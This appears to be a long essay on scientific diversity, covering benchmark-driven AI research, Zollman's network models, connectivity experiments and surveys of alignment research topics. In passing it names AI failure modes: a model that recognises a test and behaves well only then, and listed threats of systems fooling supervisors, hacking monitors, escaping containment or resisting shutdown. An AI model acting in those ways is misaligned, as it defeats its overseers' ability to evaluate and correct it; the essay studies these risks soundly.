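Galofré-Vilà's data partly support this reply. The number of universities with at least five articles in the top five journals was 92 in 2000–2004, 119 in 2010–2014 and 190 in 2020–2024, and citations also spread across more institutions. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because the *American Economic Review* began publishing many more issues a year. Graduates of lower-ranked programmes are also still less likely to publish in these journals. Baghestanian and Popov, whom Aistleitner and colleagues quote,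 estimated that a graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme had a 30% chance of publishing in the top five, compared with 10% for a graduate of a programme ranked below 100. Better students, better training and friendlier editors could all contribute to that gap.

The reply is about who gets to compete, but even a perfectly fair contest can narrow research. Suppose editors judged every paper anonymously by the same standards. This would help a talented economist from an obscure university who met those standards, but not one who thought they were wrong. Papers could then become more alike even as their authors came from a wider range of places.

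### How benchmarks changed AI research

In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals, and researchers usually compare methods on benchmarks. A benchmark is a task with a shared dataset and a score, such as the percentage of photographs a program labels correctly. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the practice to a funding problem in the 1980s. AI researchers had many rival theories and no agreed way to choose between them, and their sponsors were losing patience.

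In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not seen before, and the one with the most correct words would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants, a Carnegie Mellon system that followed rules written by people and a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won by a little that year and by a lot the next, when five more teams took part.

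Neural networks later benefited in the same way. They had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s, but in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was a lot of stigma around deep learning, the use of large, many-layered neural networks, and it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing people's minds. This is much stronger evidence that rankings help outsiders than anything in economics, because even researchers who disliked neural networks could count their mistakes.

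The winners could also set up their own institutions. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, devoted to deep learning, in 2013. It is now one of the field's leading conferences. Heterodox economists also have their own journals, but these carry little weight in tenure decisions at mainstream departments.

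The field then became what Koch and Peterson call an "epistemic monoculture", devoted to building ever-larger deep learning models. Publications on deep learning soared after 2013, while the number on other methods stayed about the same. Koch and Peterson explain this by career incentives. If a paper needs a record score to get into a good conference, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. Other strengths then count for less. Machine learning papers used to include graphs showing how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so methods that learned from few examples got credit, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs.

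The timing suggests that benchmarks were only part of the cause. For about 25 years after the first speech contest, researchers competed on benchmarks with decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks and other methods, and each was reasonably competitive. The field narrowed once one method, deep learning, could keep scoring higher with more data and computing power. Large companies had both. Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government. In a newer version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson add that deep learning also strengthened benchmarks, because models nobody could explain were hard to judge any other way.

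AI made its most dramatic progress under this monoculture, after researchers gave up much of their freedom to set their own goals. Koch and Peterson regard that progress as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs undirected exploration. They also list drawbacks of the monoculture, including models whose workings people can't easily understand, which is one of the problems that alignment researchers now have to solve.

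The joke about the lost keys also came up in this dispute. In 2017 two researchers complained in a prize speech that deep learning had become "alchemy". LeCun replied that people who stick to methods because they have a theory for them are looking under the streetlight. Wentworth uses the same joke to criticize people who want quick results. Either preference can keep researchers looking in the wrong place, and the joke doesn't help them find the right one.

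### Has AI research narrowed?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) picked out the AI papers among 1.84 million on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, and used software to identify the topics in each abstract. It measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two. Diversity had stagnated in the years before the study, even though the field was growing so fast that 60% of its papers dated from after 2018. Papers with authors from private companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic ones. Company researchers specialised in deep learning and did less work on other methods, on ethical and social questions, and on health.

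A much larger study of full texts, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests an actual decline in how much papers differ. It compared pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. Each pair was scored from 0, if the two papers used the same words equally often, to 1, if they shared no words. Computer science papers became steadily more alike over the period, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to the field's convergence on deep learning and then on generative AI.

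Some of the apparent narrowing may be due to formatting. In biomedicine, much of an apparent loss of variety came from standard statements about licences and authors' contributions, and it largely disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases. They did not make the same correction for computer science, where the share of papers with the same seven sections in the same order rose from 1% to 19%.

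AI research looks less narrow when measured by the number of papers on each topic than by their share of the total. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined five leading AI conferences. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and 3,720 in 2025, when they were 19% of the total. But the conferences grew so much that the number of other papers nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,080. Many of those papers must also have used deep learning, so they varied more in topic than in method.

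Some subjects did shrink in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares 2019–2021 with 2022–2024 and lists classical statistical inference and the theory of fairness among the topics that shrank most. This is more serious than a falling share, because an unfashionable approach needs enough people to develop it, and 50 researchers may be enough whether the field has 1,000 members or 10,000.

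### Do AI tools narrow other sciences?

Scientists in other fields who use AI may be narrowing their research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* accepted for publication, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from older statistical techniques to recent chatbots, and found 310,957 of them. James Evans, a co-author, had earlier argued that online journals narrow what researchers cite.

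Using AI seemed to benefit individual scientists. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. To measure the effect on variety, Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how wide an area random batches covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that many people were working separately around a few popular results.

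The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was the availability of data. AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so its users gather there. How popular a topic already was, or how much funders favoured it, had almost no connection with the use of AI. If this explanation is right, AI tools could narrow science in much the same way as a ranking, by rewarding each scientist for a choice that makes research as a whole less varied.

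However, the 4.63% is the difference between papers that use AI and papers that don't, not the amount by which science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, though their share is rising fast. They reduce the range of science only if scientists give up more varied work to use AI. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for changes in the variety of research within whole disciplines after language models became widely available in late 2022. They found none in physics or mathematics, and computer science had already been converging for years. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more novel papers, though the benefit depends on how scientists use it. This is compatible with the result of Hao and colleagues, because papers can each combine ideas in a new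 way and still concentrate in the same few areas. AI tools probably pull their users towards subjects with plenty of data, but there is little evidence so far that this has narrowed whole sciences.

### How much of this applies to alignment

The evidence on economics journals applies least to alignment. Much alignment research appears on arXiv, forums and company websites, and Koch and Peterson point out that companies such as OpenAI only occasionally submit their papers for formal publication. A researcher at a company or nonprofit can have a successful career without publishing in a journal, although employers and funders may have strong preferences of their own. Doctoral students and young professors, however, usually need papers at the main machine learning conferences. Safety papers at these conferences have multiplied since 2020, so more of the field now faces pressure to publish there.

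Benchmarks carry over to alignment much better than journal rankings do, because anyone can put a score in a blog post. Safety researchers already rely heavily on such scores, as Silva and Oduro found. But benchmarks suit alignment less well than speech recognition, where a listener can check the correct transcript. Researchers can measure how often today's models refuse dangerous requests, but no dataset contains the right answers about how a far more capable system will behave. A model that recognised the test and behaved well only during it would get an excellent score. Even ordinary benchmarks can mislead. *Position* (2026) notes that which method wins often depends on the choice of test set. If conferences and employers reward benchmark scores, they will draw people towards the parts of alignment that are easy to score, as Wentworth fears.

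A well-designed contest might have the opposite effect. Organisers could train a hidden flaw into a model and invite anyone to find it by any method. An outsider with an unpopular idea would have the same chance the statisticians had in 1987. The contest would encourage variety in methods, but only for the problem the organisers chose.

Klinger and colleagues found that company research is narrower and more influential. This is worrying for alignment, where companies employ many of the researchers and control the strongest models. But their data end in August 2020, before most of today's alignment research existed, and they did not examine alignment separately.

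Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, so their figures don't directly measure alignment research. Their explanation may still apply, because researchers can generate unlimited experimental data from existing language models but none from systems that nobody has built. As alignment researchers use AI tools for more of their work, questions about current models will become easier to study, but questions that need a new theory of future systems may not. That would strengthen the shared assumption that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's, even without new evidence for it.

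## Whether a community does better when its groups are kept apart

Easy communication, journal rankings and benchmarks can lead researchers to do similar work. This makes it harder to find the truth only if a community learns more when its members work differently or hear less about one another's results. Grim's cancer teams illustrated one argument that it does. Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, had already made a simpler argument in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), and much of the later debate starts from it.

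### Zollman's model

In a hypothetical example, scientists have two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more or slightly less often, but nobody knows which. Each scientist has a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely they think the new treatment is to be better. In every round, scientists whose credence is above 0.5 try the new treatment on a batch of patients, and the rest use the old one. They all then revise their credences based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

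Scientists who use the old treatment learn nothing about the new one. If everyone's credence that the new treatment is better falls below 0.5, nobody produces any more evidence about it, and if the community is wrong, it will never find out. A community that wrongly favors the new treatment will correct its mistake, because scientists who use that treatment keep producing evidence against it.

Economists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler with two machines can learn which pays better only by playing them, and every play on the worse machine costs money. Zollman took this version of the problem from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

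The scientists revise their credences by Bayes' rule. Suppose the new treatment's success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e. If it is the better treatment, the probability of a particular run of s successes and f failures is (0.5 + e)^s × (0.5 − e)^f. If it is the worse one, the two rates change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the number by which a scientist should multiply the odds (the credence divided by one minus the credence):

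new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(s − f)

Only the surplus of successes over failures matters. Let e be 0.05, so that the new treatment works either 55% or 45% of the time. A scientist with a credence of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Among ten patients who receive the new treatment, three recover and seven do not, which is a surplus of −4. The odds become

1.5 × (0.55 / 0.45)^(−4) ≈ 0.67

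This is a credence of about 0.40, so the scientist stops testing the new treatment. That may well be a mistake, because even if the treatment works 55% of the time, about 10% of batches of ten will go this badly or worse.

Whether the mistake becomes permanent depends on who else sees the results. Suppose that two of six scientists, Ada and Ben, have credences of 0.60 and each try the new treatment on ten patients, while the other four have credences of 0.45 and use the old one. Three of Ada's patients recover, and five of Ben's. If all six scientists see both sets of results, the total is eight successes and 12 failures, again a surplus of −4. Ada's and Ben's credences fall to 0.40 and the others' to about 0.27, so nobody tests the new treatment after the first round.

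If the six are instead in a ring, with Ada and Ben on opposite sides, each hears only from two neighbours. Ada still gives up, and her neighbours become more doubtful. Ben knows only about his own patients, whose results were evenly balanced, so he stays at 0.60 and keeps testing. If six of his next ten patients recover, his neighbours rise from 0.45 to 0.55 and start testing too. Good results can then spread from neighbour to neighbour until they reach Ada.

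If the new treatment is better, the chance that everyone gives up on it after the first round is about 13% when all six share their results and about 1% in the ring. When they share everything, bad luck in the combined batch of 20 patients is enough to make everyone give up, whereas in the ring Ada and Ben must each have bad luck separately. Everyone in the ring could still give up later if Ben has a bad run before anyone joins him.

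### Speed against reliability

Zollman ran the model 10,000 times for each of several networks, always making the new treatment the better one. The networks included the ring, the complete network (in which everyone hears from everyone), and a wheel (a ring with one member who exchanges results with everybody). At every group size he tried, scientists in a ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network.

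Bala and Goyal had found something similar in an infinitely large community. If the scientists stand in a line and see only their nearest neighbours, they are certain to find the truth. If a few scientists whom everybody watches, a "royal family", are added, the community may fail. Failure doesn't require famous members, since the complete network has none and did worst of all. Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six people. Among those with six, the share of possible links that existed predicted failure better than any other common measure, while inequality in the number of links made no difference.

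Sparse networks did better because an unlucky result influenced fewer people. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people switched treatments in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was nearly three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later.

Accurate results also spread slowly in a sparse network. Among the six-person networks, the success rate ranged from about 80% to about 90%, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Zollman thinks the right balance between speed and reliability depends on the circumstances. If the new treatment is worse, every network eventually gets the right answer, so a sparse one only takes longer, and more patients receive the worse treatment in the meantime.

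Sparse networks help by prolonging transient diversity, which has to last long enough for people to test each option properly. It then has to end, because a community that stays divided forever has also failed. In four of Zollman's five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two, and good results on one side could never have reached the other.

Zollman's scientists are short-sighted, because they always use the treatment that looks best now, even when testing the other would teach them something. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models people who look ahead, and finds that more contact can reduce learning among them too. They experiment less when they can learn from their neighbours' successes, so the community gathers less information as its network becomes denser. People were still best off with a moderate number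 of links, because those with too few might never hear of a discovery.

### Did a famous paper stop research on ulcers?

Philosophers often illustrate Zollman's argument with the history of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. From the nineteenth century, some researchers thought that bacteria caused them and others blamed acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. According to the usual story, his paper stopped research on the bacterial theory for about 30 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers. Nobody in this story behaves unreasonably, but a large study persuades everyone at once, like the results that Ada and Ben shared with all their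 colleagues.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann checked whether there was any bacterial research for Palmer to stop. They searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study, and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. By contrast, 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term.

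The bacterial theory had therefore lost nearly all its support before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons seemed to cure ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. During the Second World War, when ulcers became common among soldiers, many doctors began to blame stress.

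Radomski and colleagues also find the usual story implausible in itself, because the more people read a flawed paper, the more likely somebody is to notice the flaw. Other researchers had already warned about Palmer's method, in a paper he cited. When scientists widely publicise a mistaken result, they usually cause a controversy, which keeps both theories under consideration.

The paper count is good evidence that Palmer did not cause researchers to abandon the theory, although it covers only one language and one database, and doesn't show what happened before 1943. If failed attempts to reproduce the early results discouraged everyone, bad news may still have spread too widely, but decades before Palmer. Until someone shows that this happened, Zollman's argument lacks a clear historical example.

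The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He worked independently of the consensus, but he could not publish his results or convince the Greek authorities, who eventually fined him. Patients elsewhere therefore benefited very little from his independence.

### When the advantage disappears

In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, and each scientist tried a treatment 1,000 times per round. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other numbers. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5%.

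This happens because the evidence becomes less likely to mislead. At a true success rate of 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials contains more failures than successes about 46% of the time, so it is hardly more informative than a coin toss. That chance falls to about 25% at a true rate of 51%, and to about 5% at 52.5%. A sparse network helps by limiting the spread of misleading results, so it helps less when those results are rare.

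Larger groups also benefit less from limiting communication, because they collect more data. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, about 100 times as long as the complete network's 20. The ring's advantage grew when each scientist had fewer trials per round. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in Zollman's model where the ring was less accurate, but in most of the cases they tried, it was slower without being more accurate.

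Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner conclude that reducing contact helps only when researchers are few, batches of data are small and the options are hard to tell apart. Even then they object to it, because data are already scarce and each scientist would see less of them. They would rather have more stubborn or adventurous scientists, who keep testing both options, or stricter standards for the evidence needed to accept or reject a theory. Both let everyone use all the data. In an early draft (2016), they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they say only that their results should make people somewhat less confident that such benefits are common in real communities.

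The softer wording seems right, because nobody knows which settings of the model resemble a real field. Alignment research may be closer to Zollman's settings than most of medicine is, because the field is small, only a fraction of its researchers work on any one question, and many of its experiments give ambiguous results.

Zollman's original settings are also peculiar in that choosing the wrong treatment hardly matters. If the two treatments work 50% and 50.1% of the time, a community that settles on the worse one loses one recovery in every thousand patients. In the model, the same number, e, determines both how much better one option is and how easily anyone can detect the difference. In alignment, though, two methods might perform almost equally well on today's models and very differently on more capable ones. Early evidence would then often mislead researchers, and a wrong choice could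 still do serious harm.

### Other sources of diversity, and who gains from them

A community can stay diverse without cutting contact between its groups. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews several ways this happens in simulations, and who benefits varies a good deal among them.

Stubborn scientists need more bad results before they give up, so they keep testing an option that everyone else has abandoned. A mild confirmation bias, meaning a tendency to engage more with evidence that fits one's existing views, has much the same effect. The extra data helps the whole community, but the stubborn scientist tends to get worse results, since the unpopular option is usually worse. Scientists who are very stubborn and also hear from few colleagues may never see enough contrary evidence to change their minds. Some simulated communities of this kind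 were still divided after 10,000 rounds.

Scientists could instead sometimes test an option they think is worse. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated communities in which people do this often, and found that complete networks did better than rings. Frequent exploration already keeps such a community from giving up on an option too soon, so more contact only helps. But each scientist would rather leave the exploring to others and read about the results, so Wu and O'Connor want funders to help coordinate who works on what.

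Moderate distrust between two groups can help both, because if each partly discounts the other's evidence, neither follows the other's early results too quickly. Very strong distrust slows agreement so much that the community learns less. Distrust also does harm when people doubt only those who disagree with them, because the community may then split into camps that never agree.

In another simulation that Wu and O'Connor describe, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, which continues to learn from everyone. The dominant group has less evidence, so it spends longer testing inferior options. The marginalised group learns from all of this testing and more often reaches the right answer. The arrangement is ethically objectionable, and it is also wasteful because the dominant group ignores the people most likely to be right.

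Companies that keep their research secret are in a similar position, because they read what academics publish but don't share their own results. In the simulations, this leaves the academics with less evidence, so they explore for longer, and the companies learn from that exploration. The secrecy prolongs diversity, but only the companies benefit. Wu and O'Connor favour requiring companies to share more.

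An AI company that read everyone's safety research and kept its own private would have this advantage. Some people might welcome that, since the companies that build powerful systems most need to know which safety methods work. But companies keep secrets from each other too, so one could repeat a mistake that another had already discovered. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the company's findings were right.

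Communities can also choose what kind of information to share. In an example from Zollman, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, and you draw two blue and one red, but the first three people have all announced red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, and the second announcement makes red more likely. You therefore say red too, as will everyone after you who reasons the same way. The group can be unanimously wrong even if its members have together drawn enough marbles to know the answer.

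Everyone in this example behaves rationally, but later announcements add almost no information because people hear one another's conclusions and not the evidence. If each person announced the marbles they had drawn, every draw would add information. Researchers who know only that many capable colleagues have chosen an agenda are in the same position as the people late in the line. This suggests a milder remedy than separation, which is to share data freely but ask people to form their own view before they hear anyone else's.

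### Landscapes with many hills

Bad luck causes the mistakes in Zollman's model, but a community can also settle on a poor answer when all its results are accurate. The possible solutions to a problem can be pictured as locations in a landscape, with better solutions higher up. If there is only one hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the best solution. A rugged landscape has many hills, and a climber can get stuck on top of a low one, where every small step leads down. Grim's combinations of radiation and chemotherapy form a rugged landscape, and the "best in show" that well-connected teams settle on may be the top of a low hill.

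In simulations that Wu and O'Connor discuss, groups with fewer connections took longer but tended to find higher hills. Collecting more data does not help a group that is stuck on a low hill, because measuring that hill more precisely gives no information about higher ones elsewhere. The stricter standards of evidence that Rosenstock and colleagues recommend would therefore help much less here than in Zollman's model, but adventurous scientists would still be useful.

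### What happened when people tried it

Researchers have tested these ideas on people. In Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, participants guessed numbers and received scores, which their neighbours in a network could also see. People in a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when another solution was just as good. Rosenstock and colleagues took the results to suggest that less connected groups do better on harder searches. Later experiments and simulations in *Learning along with others* (2013) also showed that the best network depends on how hard the search is.

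Derex and Boyd (2016) report the most striking result in favour of separation in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They asked 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 attempts to raise the remedy's score, and combined three ingredients each time. Two of the 56 possible starting combinations unlocked a new ingredient, one leading to path A and the other to path B. Players could unlock better ingredients as they moved along either path, but after the third step they could go further only by combining what they had found on both paths.

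In 12 of the groups, all six players saw one another's results throughout. Each of the other 12 groups began as three separate pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
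| Reached the third step on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached the third step on both paths, and all seven went on to combine them, which no fully connected group did. If the amount of contact made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in 200. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but their remedies stopped improving after an average of 35 attempts. Their players quickly adopted whatever worked for somebody else, and once they had advanced along one path, the first steps on the other looked like a waste of effort.

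In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. In the other two, pairs had started on different paths, but the less successful pairs switched to the better path as soon as they saw it. More groups advanced on path A than on path B, perhaps because players liked to combine warm-coloured ingredients. People who share a preference like this can make the same choice without meeting.

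Derex and Boyd built the game so that the best solutions needed both paths, so their result shows that separation can help with problems of this form, but not that real scientific problems often take this form. The game also made it easy to learn from a visitor. Derex and Boyd note that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups lose skills and invent things more slowly, so an intermediate amount of contact is probably best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, reached the same conclusion with a model.

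The main experiment on the other side, Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), is much larger. They ran 256 experiments over the web, and in each one 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding location. They tried eight networks, some of which spread information faster than others. Groups in the faster networks did better, even though the rewards formed a rugged landscape with features that should have favoured the slower ones. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* lists this experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, although the experiment's main result was the opposite.

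A third experiment again favoured separation. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which 180 people worked on a prediction problem, half in networks that spread information quickly and half in slower ones. The slower networks produced better solutions in every trial.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the type of problem. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump from any location to any other, so a group stuck on a low hill could escape with one lucky guess. In the virus game, each discovery depended on earlier ones, and a player who changed paths had to start again near the beginning. Many scientific approaches are more like the virus game, since a researcher who changes approach may need years to learn new methods.

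Whether slower or faster networks do better also depends on how people learn from one another. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both results in simulations. Slower networks did better when people copied the most successful person they could see, and faster networks did better when people copied what most of their contacts were doing. Faster networks probably did better in the second case because people who copy the majority don't switch to an approach just because it succeeded early for one person, so the group keeps its variety even when everyone is in contact.

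People in contact can work together instead of copying each other. *Copy or collaborate?* simulated groups whose members could do both. When members spent at least one of the ten rounds collaborating before they started to copy, fully connected groups found better solutions than sparsely connected ones, both at best and on average. In these simulations, the harm came from copying too early rather than from having many connections.

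Evidence on ordinary working teams gives less support to separation. According to *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties*, a review of 37 studies of teams with three to 15 members found that teams with more internal links performed modestly better. Other studies found that a moderate number of links was best, and some found no relationship between links and performance. These teams were much smaller than a research field, and most had probably never faced a problem like the virus game. The better teams may also have had more links because success made people keener to talk to their colleagues.

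### When separation helps

Keeping groups apart almost always slows learning, so it is worth considering only for hard problems, where an early answer is likely to look good without being the best. Much of alignment seems to fit this description. Several approaches can produce respectable results on current models, and researchers may discover only much later that one of them can't be taken any further. For easier work, such as finding bugs in a monitoring system, sharing results as quickly as possible works best.

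The evidence also has to be weak but still informative. If e is zero in Zollman's formula, every result multiplies the odds by one, so data never changes anyone's mind. Parts of alignment may be close to this case, since they concern systems that nobody can test yet. For these questions, better tests would help more than any change in who talks to whom.

The third requirement is time. The partly connected groups in the virus game were behind for the first half of the experiment, so separation would have looked like a mistake if the experiment had ended then. People who expect dangerous AI systems to arrive soon therefore have a good reason to prefer fast exchange between groups, even if it raises the risk of settling on the wrong method.

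Separate groups must eventually exchange results, in a way that gives the less fashionable group a hearing, which Lykoudis never got. The timing matters, because two of Derex and Boyd's groups lost their variety as soon as the pairs met. Two alignment teams could reduce the risk of losing variety by working separately on the same problem until both had results worth comparing, and then sharing all their data and methods at once.

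Keeping the two teams apart would be useless if both began with the same idea, as the pairs who all took the same path did. Alignment researchers who took the same courses and experiment on the same language models may share a preference they have never noticed.

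## How varied alignment research is now

Alignment researchers work on dozens of topics, but groups with different topics may still use the same methods, study the same AI systems or expect the same kind of disaster. Whether the field looks varied depends on which of these one counts.

### Topics

The fullest list of current work is an annual survey, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. According to its *Methodology*, the editors gathered more than 3,000 links to papers and posts for the 2025 edition. The finished list has about 800 links, sorted into about 70 research agendas. The previous year's list had about 300 links; it grew partly because the field did and partly because the editors searched more thoroughly. The survey covers technical work on advanced AI and leaves out policy and misuse.

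Some of these agendas are focused programmes at one company, such as Anthropic's attempt to trace the circuits inside its models. Others have no leader, such as "iterative alignment", in which engineers keep adjusting a model to improve its answers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to see how it fails, has the most links (57). Sparse coding, a way of splitting a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret, is second (44). The smaller agendas include a study of the brain circuits behind human social instincts and a theory of how an AI system could modify itself without losing its aims.

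The entries contain 772 links in 74 agendas, and the effective number of agendas is about 42. The review also sorts the agendas into seven broad groups, and the effective number of groups is only about 4.5. Three groups account for 79% of the links: controlling what current models do, reading their internal workings, and testing them. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of possible work on AI reliability and security, arranged in 20 categories. None of these totals is the correct one, but "monoculture" would poorly describe the topics on any of the lists.

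Alignment research would look much less varied if measured by the number of people doing each kind of work instead of the number of links. The review's editors guess that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, mostly at AI companies, yet that work has only 18 links. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has ten links, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that only eight people work at active organisations devoted to it.

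The review may also miss the most unusual work, such as ideas that exist only in private documents. Its editors admit that they mostly find "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about.

### Which problems attract the work

The editors also guessed which of 13 core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They took the problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad, which reflects one particular view of the field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives these totals, and an agenda can count towards several problems:

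| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may produce unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be disastrous | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| Advanced systems will tend to seek survival and resources, whatever their goals | 8 |
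| A contained system might escape | 8 |
| A system with goals has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Efforts to prevent a catastrophe should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |
| AI systems with humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| People may be unable to bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
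| Plans that would prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The top three problems receive 62% of all assignments. Few agendas address the risk that somebody else deploys an unsafe system first, but this doesn't necessarily mean the risk is neglected, because it is largely a matter for policy, which the review leaves out. It is more worrying that only six agendas address resistance to shutdown, because this is a technical problem, and people who can't switch a system off may not get a chance to correct their other mistakes.

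High totals are not entirely reassuring either. The editors did not record what would make each agenda fail, so the table can't show how many independent attempts each problem has.

### What reaches the conferences

Safety research at the main machine learning conferences covers a narrower range. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and found 2,328 on safety. Four subjects account for 73% of these: interpretability (28% on its own), alignment training, red-teaming and adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to cause errors). The classification has 17 subjects, but the papers are only about as varied as if they were split evenly among six (the effective number of subjects).

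These conferences alone give a distorted picture of the field. They published nine papers on AI control in the whole period, while the Shallow Review lists 22 pieces of work on it from a single year. Some unconventional work is too new to have appeared at the conferences, and some of its authors never submit to them.

Most of the growth in safety papers at these conferences comes from outside the established safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Newcomers from elsewhere in machine learning may bring new methods, or they may choose safety topics that already do well at conferences. The published totals don't show which, because they don't break down the two groups' topics separately.

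AI companies' safety research also covers a narrow range of topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted the equivalent of 255 company papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and found them concentrated in testing, evaluation and alignment. Companies published little on the risks that appear after a model's release, although they have the best data on how people use their models.

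### How the mix has changed

A history of AI safety posted on a forum in 2026 lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, influential papers and grants. In 2005–2013, 67% of the events concerned foundations and strategy, which includes philosophical work on long-term risks, the theory of agents and forecasting. By 2024–2026 that share had fallen to 6%, while the share for technical safety, which includes interpretability, evaluations and control, had risen to about 60%.

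The author warns that these totals reflect the events collected, which may differ from what happened, and that the collection covers recent years in much more detail. The first period also has only nine events, six of them foundational (67%), while the last has 82, about five of them foundational (6%). Foundational work therefore lost most of its share because other work grew.

Alignment research seems to have become less varied. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had studied long-term risks since 2005, closed in 2024. The same year, MIRI moved from technical research to communication and policy. These were two of the oldest organisations in the field.

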